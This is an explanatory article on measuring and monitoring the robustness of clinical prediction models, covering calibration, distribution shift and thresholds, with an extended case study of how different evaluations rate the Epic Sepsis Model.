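# Measuring and Monitoring the Robustness of Machine-Learning Models in High-Stakes Decisions

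## What robustness means and how it is measured

Robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps its performance when its inputs or surroundings differ from those its developers built and tested it on. Such a model is a program that derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. It may, for instance, use earlier patients' records to estimate the chance that a current patient will deteriorate. Hospitals, lenders and makers of aircraft and cars use these models where errors do serious harm. Work on robustness begins before release, when developers test how far performance falls as conditions change, and continues afterwards, when the organisation running the model has to notice such changes.

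Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One of them, System A, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and ward teams review a list of patients whose risk passes a fixed alert level. In tests before release, its AUROC was 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a random patient who deteriorates scores higher than a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks have the right spread, was 1.01. After the first six months of use, the AUROC was 0.78 and the slope was 0.71. A slope that far below 1 means the predictions had become too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Nobody had changed the model, its input fields or the alert level, but during those six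 months recent vital signs and pending laboratory results were missing more often when the model ran.

Whether System A failed depends on what its owners had claimed for it. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the stability of a target under specific changes to something else, the modifier. Two limits complete the definition: a domain, which is the range of changes in question, and a tolerance, which is the largest movement in the target that the user will accept. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

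d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in the domain D,

where T_m is the target once M takes the value m, d is a distance and α is the tolerance. For a model in use, this amounts to a claim with three parts: a performance measure, a set of changes and an acceptable loss. Suppose the hospital had asked that AUROC fall by no more than 0.05 in ordinary use. System A meets that demand. Had the hospital asked for a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, System A would have missed it in the first six months, when the slope was already 0.88.

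A small drop in performance does not make a model good if it was poor to begin with. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory-prediction models, therefore scores each model on its quality relative to a naive baseline as well as its stability under shift. A sensible requirement for System A would also set a minimum level of performance, in addition to the limit on how far it may drop.

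### Training data, test data, scores and thresholds

Developers usually split their past cases at random into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and hold back the test data for a final estimate of the error. Each case has a label, which is the true outcome. For System A, the label is whether the patient went to intensive care within 24 hours. For a new patient with inputs x, the model returns a score s(x), often a probability, and the hospital acts when the score passes a threshold.

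Because all three sets come from one pool, a test result holds only for future cases that resemble the pool. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly from irrelevant marks, such as hooks at the edges of the images. They also describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading diabetic eye disease but, in a later field study in Thailand, could not grade many images because of the lighting.

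External validation, which tests the finished model on data from another place or period, catches some of these failures. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, treats it as the minimum for clinical credibility and warns that success at one outside site does not guarantee success at another. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used at hundreds of US hospitals, reached an AUROC of only 0.63 in one such test. Many models are never tested this way. The review *Artificial intelligence in orthopedic trauma surgery* found any form of external or independent validation in only 22 studies, about 15% of the total.

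### Performance measures and their blind spots

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies 32 performance measures to a single data set, and the counts from that data set are enough to define the main measures. The model, ADNEX, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative and an advanced operation. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the counts are as follows.

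| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Score below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both are calculated separately for women with and without cancer, which the surgeon cannot yet tell apart when deciding, so neither gives a flagged woman's risk of cancer. Positive predictive value (PPV) gives that risk as the share of flagged women who had cancer, here 414 of 578, or 72%. PPV leaves out the cases the model missed, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. All three figures apply to a single threshold.

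AUROC summarises the ranking across all thresholds, and for ADNEX it is 0.91. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they are accurate as probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold. Some researchers distrust AUROC for rare outcomes and prefer measures built on PPV and sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that AUROC is misleading, because it is meant to measure discrimination, not the consequences of errors. They add that no AUROC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful.

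Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risk, and 23% more tumours proved malignant than the sum of its probabilities implied. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts cases into groups by predicted probability, takes the absolute gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

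ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean prediction in group b − observed frequency in group b|

If a model's mean prediction is 10% for 100 patients, of whom 15 deteriorate, and 30% for another 100, of whom 25 deteriorate, its ECE is 0.05. The ECE does not show that the predictions are too low for the first group and too high for the second, and grouping the patients differently could change it. A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the average risk, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help in deciding whom to treat.

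These measures can change by different amounts when a model is used at a new site. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that sensitivity usually drops modestly at new sites, while specificity and calibration often worsen. A developer who reports only sensitivity would therefore miss most of the decline in performance.

Worst-subgroup performance is the lowest value of a chosen measure across a set of groups, such as age bands, hospitals or types of scanner. It covers only the groups that someone has defined and recorded. Figures for small groups are also unreliable. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases with the outcome before assessing a model, and many subgroups have far fewer. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*,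 reports that fairness measures for clinical models still take little account of this uncertainty or of people who belong to several groups at once.

Expected cost is the average harm per patient, with each kind of error weighted by its severity. If a missed cancer is considered nine times as bad as a needless advanced operation, the expected cost of using ADNEX at the 10% threshold is (9 × 20 + 1 × 164) / 894, or 0.38 units per woman. The corresponding figure is 0.51 for giving everyone advanced surgery and 4.4 for giving everyone conservative surgery. This comparison bears directly on whether to use the model, but it depends on a cost ratio that people disagree about. Because expected cost is an average, it also doesn't show which women the errors affect.

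### Three kinds of distribution shift

The second part of a robustness claim names the changes. Let x stand for the inputs to a hospital risk score like System A and y for the outcome, 1 if the patient goes to intensive care and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs, and it factorises in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is the mix of patients, and P(y | x) is the risk of the outcome for a patient with given readings. P(y) is the overall rate of the outcome, and P(x | y) is the distribution of readings among patients with the outcome and among those without it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of these change and which stay the same.

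Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), does not. If a hospital opens a ward for the elderly, older patients become more common, but an 80-year-old with given readings carries the same risk as before. A model that had learned this relation exactly would still give correct probabilities. Real models become less accurate because their training data included few such patients, so they estimate these patients' risk poorly.

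Under prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Suppose the score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients deteriorate. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 80 who deteriorate and 90 who do not, so its PPV is 47%. The hospital then admits many milder cases, and the share of patients who deteriorate falls to 2%, but the distribution of patient characteristics within each group stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity do not change, because each depends only on P(x | y). But the score now flags 16 patients who deteriorate and 98 who do not, so its PPV falls to 14%.

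The probabilities need correction too. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of every score by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the old prevalence and π is the new one. A patient with a score of 30% under the old prevalence has a true risk of about 7% under the new one. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can use this formula to correct all of the model's scores.

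Concept shift has no such general remedy, because the relation between readings and outcome changes. For example, the hospital might open an intermediate-care unit and send it patients who would once have gone to intensive care. Prevalence shift also changes P(y | x), but it leaves P(x | y) fixed, so the change depends on a single number. Under concept shift, both conditional distributions change, and they can change in any direction. González and colleagues conclude that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind and that the model has to be retrained, possibly on new labelled cases.

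In practice, several conditions usually change at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, evaluated more than 100,000 models on 168 pairs of source and target data and found that simultaneous shifts typically hurt performance more than single shifts. Tests that vary one condition at a time will therefore tend to overstate a model's robustness.

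### Average, worst subgroup and worst input

After choosing a performance measure and the changes to consider, a developer can state robustness in three ways that differ greatly in strength. The weakest describes average performance on shifted data, such as the mean loss on cases from a new hospital. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a way to extend this from one new data set to many, by requiring that expected loss above a baseline grow at most in proportion to the distance between the new distribution and the original. The constant of proportionality measures the model's fragility.

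Overall accuracy can be high even when a model often fails for one subgroup. If the score is right for 95% of 900 patients and for 60% of another 100, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A developer making a claim about the worst subgroup would report the 60%. Formally, the developer bounds the highest expected loss in any group instead of the expected loss over all patients.

The strictest version concerns the worst input within a set. Around each case x the developer draws a set U(x) of permitted alterations, and, in the formulation of *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), an adversary may pick any point in it. The quantity to bound is the average over cases of

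max over x′ in U(x) of loss(f(x′), y),

where f is the model. For the hospital score, U(x) might contain every set of readings within the measurement error of the thermometer and the blood-pressure cuff. The model passes for a patient only if no combination of those readings produces a wrong decision. When a developer can prove this for the whole set, as in work on aircraft collision avoidance, the result is certified robustness. The proof covers nothing outside the set, and a missing blood test is outside it. Whether the strict version is worth pursuing depends on the setting. Freiesleben and Grote observe that resistance to deliberate attack may be pivotal for a self-driving car and irrelevant to an epidemiologist who estimates the spread of a virus.

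### How much loss is acceptable

The tolerance should come from the decision that the model supports. Let p be a patient's true probability of deterioration, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_M. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

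If missing a deterioration is nine times as harmful as calling the critical-care team needlessly, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The hospital then accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary advanced operation, and a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as harmful. Many developers instead pick the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

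The same error can be serious for one decision and harmless for another. Suppose that after a shift, patients with a predicted risk of 15% have a true risk of 8%. A hospital with a threshold of 10% raises an alarm for each of them, with an expected loss of 0.92 units, compared with 0.72 for not raising one. A hospital with a threshold of 40% would not raise an alarm at either risk, so the error doesn't affect its decisions. Flores and colleagues conclude that a model needs good calibration around the threshold, or across a band of thresholds if prevalence may vary, and can be wrong elsewhere without affecting decisions.

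The formula assumes that scores are true probabilities. In the ADNEX data, with costs of 9 to 1, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost was 6% rather than the 10% the formula gives, which is consistent with the model underestimating risk. A threshold derived from costs becomes wrong whenever calibration drifts, and for System A calibration drifted well before AUROC did.

### Watching inputs, outputs and errors

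Monitoring checks whether a claim of robustness still holds after a model is released. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. It describes the methods of monitoring, and even the vocabulary, as immature. Monitoring a predictive model involves watching three things.

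Inputs are available immediately. A hospital can track the age of its patients, the share of missing laboratory values, or the delay before readings reach the model. Outputs, such as the average score or the number of alerts per day, are available just as quickly. Because the model computes the score from the inputs, outputs add no information about the outcome, but tracking them filters out input changes that don't affect the score. Only errors, the differences between predictions and labels, measure performance directly.

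Evidence is mixed on how well input problems indicate model errors. Kopanitsa found that in System A, missing values and delayed data were much more strongly associated with declining calibration than patient demographics were, and that across the four systems these signals changed before or alongside the decline. These results are encouraging, but they come from one organisation and show only association. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the correlation between such signals and actual performance loss as weak, citing earlier studies of production systems. A short delay in one important input may do much more harm than a whole block of missing columns.

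The same change in inputs can also have different causes. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They estimated its current performance without new labels by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resembled the new data. When users had really become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on F1, a kind of average of PPV and sensitivity. When a simulated database fault had set the activity of half the users to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change.

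There is also a limit in principle. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift using the data alone. A concept shift that leaves P(x) unchanged does not show up in the model's inputs or outputs, so the intermediate-care unit in the example above would change the meaning of every score without changing the dashboard.

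Only labels can settle such cases, so the kind of monitoring that is possible depends on how long they take to arrive. In Kopanitsa's study, labels took 1 to 3 days for System A, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model, 7 to 30 days for an imaging model and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic model. The ward can check its errors every week, but a bank learns of a loan default months after its decision. Until then, the bank has to rely on inputs and outputs, and it may make thousands more loans before it learns that the model has gone wrong.

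Labels can also mislead when the model influences the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a low predicted chance of survival, more of those patients die, and the prediction looks accurate. Because of such self-fulfilling predictions, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) concluded that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients. They argued that evaluation should also cover the model's effect on treatment decisions and outcomes.

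## A sepsis alarm in US hospitals: how the choice of metric changes the verdict

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot tell whether a patient is developing it. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to a large share of US hospitals, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It adds up weighted inputs from the patient's record and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. A penalty during fitting discourages large weights. Epic fitted the model to pooled data from three healthcare organisations. The software recalculates the score several times an hour and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. Each hospital sets its own threshold,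 and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

Published results for the model vary widely, even though labels for sepsis arrive within days or weeks. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) obtained AUROCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 for version 1 from the same patients at the same hospital by changing only which of the model's scores they counted.

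### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

The best-known outside test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Researchers at the University of Michigan examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

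At a threshold of 6, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 septic patients and missed 1,709 (67%). Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the 843 received timely antibiotics, so the alarm may have added little to their care. Only 183 did not, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong. According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between the two sets of results to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently, and dated onset to when a clinician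 intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### Scores from before and after treatment

Version 1 also uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor who suspects sepsis has ordered them. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the rise looks like a successful prediction, even though the doctor suspected it first. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, and they designed their study to measure how much of the model's apparent accuracy depends on it.

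The researchers took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and gave each stay its highest score up to a cut-off time. They then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
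|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the top row is even better than Epic's published range, so the choice of scores can by itself account for a gap as large as the one between Epic and Michigan. But that result includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, which come too late to warn anyone. In the bottom row, which is closest to what a hospital wants to buy, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The difference between the last two rows affects most cases, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis a treatment order came before the patient met the criteria.

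Part of the decline occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no inputs that reflect doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Missing information therefore seems to explain a good part of the drop, and reliance on clinicians' behaviour seems to explain some of the rest. The study covers one medical centre, and a lactate test is an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, since a doctor may order one for other reasons.

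*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023, when version 1 was in use with a threshold of 6. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 involved sepsis at some point, for a PPV of 31%. Counting only the 550 visits in which sepsis began within six hours after the alert, the PPV was 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, and in half of the 2,253 visits the alert came after sepsis had already begun.

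### Differences between hospitals and over time

Results also vary widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for version 1 from 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients. The combined AUROC was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, lies entirely below Epic's range. AUROCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance, and they caution that the pooled figure doesn't show how well the model will perform at any particular hospital.

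Nine of those 11 results come from a single network of hospitals. Sepsis affected 12% of patients in the hospital with the lowest AUROC, compared with about 4% to 5% in the two hospitals with the highest. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

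Conditions can also change quickly within a hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, allowing at most one per patient per day. Between the third week before a health system's first case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The departure of healthier patients cannot explain the whole increase in that share, because it would have reached only 14% even if none of the patients who left had had an alert. The rest must have come from new patients or from sicker ones.

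The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Nobody could tell from the number of alerts whether the model had become less accurate or the patients sicker, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar discrimination in patients with and without COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts. The hospital had good reason to act whether or not the model had become less accurate, because staff had more alerts to answer in a crisis and hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis, which calls for different treatment from a viral infection.

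### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires both a suspected infection and a measured worsening in organ function. Hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

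Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems, starting as soon as each began using version 2. They counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold that would catch 60% of cases at each site and calculated the other measures at that threshold.

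| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

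The AUROCs are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for version 2, and two sites exceed that range. Michigan and Oregon had the lowest values, and each contributed one large referral hospital with complex cases. Emory and MetroHealth include community or safety-net hospitals, and most sepsis there began in the emergency department, where patients tend to arrive already infected. Wong and colleagues think the model detects this kind of sepsis more easily than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay.

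The thresholds matter more to a hospital setting up the alarm. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms. Because the scores are not probabilities, a hospital cannot use the formula in the previous section to calculate the right threshold from how harmful each type of error is. It has to determine the threshold using data from its own patients.

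Two features of the study make the results look better. First, it excludes some early cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of all septic patients. If the alarm gives none of them a usable warning, it catches 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. An alarm could not have given even an hour's notice of these cases, but a hospital that expects to catch 60% of its sepsis should know that the figure excludes them.

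All four systems had also tuned the model to their own patients before switching it on, so the results don't show how version 2 performs as Epic ships it. A hospital that lacks the data or staff for tuning cannot assume it will get the same results. Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 past visits or stays.

The alarm can also influence its own labels. A patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it may help create a case that is then counted as a correct prediction, and retuning on such cases could carry the error into the next version. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change when version 2 replaced version 1, which suggests the effect of the switch was small. But version 1 was already sending alerts at every site, so the comparison can't show what the rates would be without an alarm.

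### The effect of the sepsis definition

The definition of sepsis also matters for version 2. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally tuned version 2 on 198,494 visits and stays in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores. They checked the same scores against three common definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under SEP-1, the basis for reporting hospital quality to Medicare, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition.

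The model does best on SEP-1 when judged by AUROC but best on Sepsis-3 when judged by PPV. The PPV was 11.4% for Sepsis-3 and 6.8% for SEP-1 at the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity against specificity. One reason is that only 1.2% of patients met the SEP-1 definition, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3, so a flagged patient is less likely to be a SEP-1 case even if the model ranks patients better by that definition.

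Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of Kamran and colleagues, and version 2 performed much better than version 1. Under Sepsis-3, its AUROC did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate test. Wong and colleagues found a smaller effect at their four sites, where counting only scores from before the earliest culture, lactate or antibiotic order lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03. Version 2 appears to detect some sepsis before doctors act on it, although the lactate result suggests that it sometimes does so only shortly before they act.

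### PPV and the sepsis rate

PPV follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, here the sepsis rate π:

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Michigan's figures for version 2 are a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.83 and a sepsis rate of 4.1%. Among 1,000 stays, 41 involve sepsis, and the alarm catches about 25 of them. It wrongly flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. In total it flags about 188 stays, 25 of which involve sepsis, so the PPV is 0.13.

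If a prevalence shift halves the sepsis rate to 2.05%, then among 1,000 patients the alarm catches about 12 of the 20 or 21 cases and wrongly flags 167 patients, so the PPV falls to about 0.07. The workload hardly changes, but half as many patients benefit. To return to a PPV of 0.13 at the same sensitivity, the hospital would need a specificity of about 0.92, which means halving the false-alarm rate.

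Something similar happened with version 1 at Michigan. At the same threshold of 6, the 2021 validation found a PPV of 12%, while Kamran and colleagues found 8% with a nearly identical AUROC. The sepsis rate was 6.6% in the first group of patients and 4.9% in the second. Putting the lower rate into the formula, with the sensitivity of 0.33 and specificity of 0.83 from the 2021 study, gives a PPV of 9%. Most of the apparent decline therefore occurred because sepsis was rarer in the second group.

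Real hospitals with less sepsis often differ in other ways. MetroHealth has less than half Michigan's sepsis rate but a higher PPV, because the model's specificity there is 0.96. To predict its PPV, a hospital needs its own sepsis rate and the model's sensitivity and specificity on its own patients rather than another site's.

### Counting per stay and per prediction

Most studies of the Epic model give each hospital stay one score, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a week-long stay has several hundred. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested how much this simplification matters. They used 31,951 stays from late 2024 at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where version 2 of the model was running silently and without local tuning. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays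 (3.3%). They counted any score of 25 or more as an alert, using the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

The per-stay evaluation based the usual measures on 31,951 scores, one for each patient. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for those without sepsis, it was the highest score of the whole stay.

In the per-prediction evaluation, Tuttle and colleagues tested the scores every hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They calculated the AUROC and the other measures for each hour, then averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

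A hypothetical patient's score reaches 30 at hour 5, drops to 12, then rises to 28 at hour 38 and stays there until sepsis begins at hour 40. If results are counted per stay, this is one success, because the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis is 28, and the early alert is not counted. If they are counted per prediction, the early alert is a false alarm at each hourly check that includes it, because sepsis did not follow within eight hours. The low scores from hour 32 to hour 37 are misses, and only the checks at hours 38 and 39 are successes.

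On the Tufts patients, the AUROC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per stay and about 4% per prediction, or about 6 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues then simulated muting, a common way to spare staff from repeated alerts, by suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one. With muting, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

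Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay figure is biased upwards and also measures something different. To choose which score to count, the analyst needs to know when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows. Sensitivity then refers to an eight-hour window and specificity to an entire stay, so an AUROC that combines them matches no decision a clinician faces. The results exclude false alerts that septic patients trigger before the window. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave early, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them.

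Part of this design could lower the model's measured performance, because a maximum score over a whole stay should be higher than one over eight hours. But at Tufts, the median stay without sepsis lasted 4.7 hours, so more than half of those patients had fewer scores than an eight-hour window could hold. The median stay with sepsis lasted 6.8 days.

Tuttle and colleagues concede that the evaluation per prediction also has weaknesses, since its results depend on the length of the windows and are harder to interpret clinically. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the time horizon strongly affects Michigan's results for version 2. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within 4 hours, staff must evaluate 69 alerts to find one case. That number falls to 35 with a 12-hour horizon and to 8 when the horizon is the rest of the stay. The AUROC, however, worsens from 0.75 at 4 hours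 to 0.72 for the rest of the stay. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that neither method fully solves the problem and that the choice should depend on how the hospital uses the scores.

Other evaluations of version 2 per prediction found much higher AUROCs than 0.62. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an 8-hour horizon. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, and the averaging probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, while the other two teams reported one AUROC for all scores together. That includes easy comparisons, such as between a seriously ill inpatient and someone sent home from the emergency department with a sprained wrist. Dutta and colleagues' results by type of visit show how much these comparisons can raise the AUROC. The AUROC per stay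 was 0.89 across all patients, 68% of whom went home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

The 0.53 under muting also needs careful interpretation. Tuttle and colleagues explain that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that counts as false, and muting then silences the alarm in the hours when it would have been right. This danger is real because 72% of sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of admission, and eight hours of silence can cover most of that time. But a nurse who has responded to an early alert may watch the patient more closely afterwards, and the simulation doesn't account for that. Wong and colleagues, who also simulated eight hours of silence, found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the alarm with muting on,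 since that is how its staff will use it.

### What a hospital should settle before it buys

Hospitals that still run version 1 have good reason to switch to version 2. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, and version 2 did better at all four sites, on every measure and at every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, PPV ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 for version 1 and from 0.13 to 0.26 for version 2, so staff using version 2 would have to evaluate roughly half as many patients to catch the same number of cases.

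Deciding whether to run either version is harder. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% would be a reasonable compromise between useful alerts and staff fatigue. Version 2's PPV is far lower, and Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which it passed 50%. But the PPV a hospital can accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the PPV per stay at Tufts, the alarm is worth using only if missing a case does at least 6 times as much harm as a needless check. If staff respond afresh to every hourly prediction, the required ratio rises to 24. Both figures assume that every true alert leads to earlier treatment, which doesn't happen when the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

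Evidence on patient outcomes would be more useful for judging the Epic model than any of these ratios, but there is little of it. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes. It compared patients before and after one hospital introduced version 1, and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in the later group. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the later group. The study by Wong and colleagues was not designed to measure deaths.

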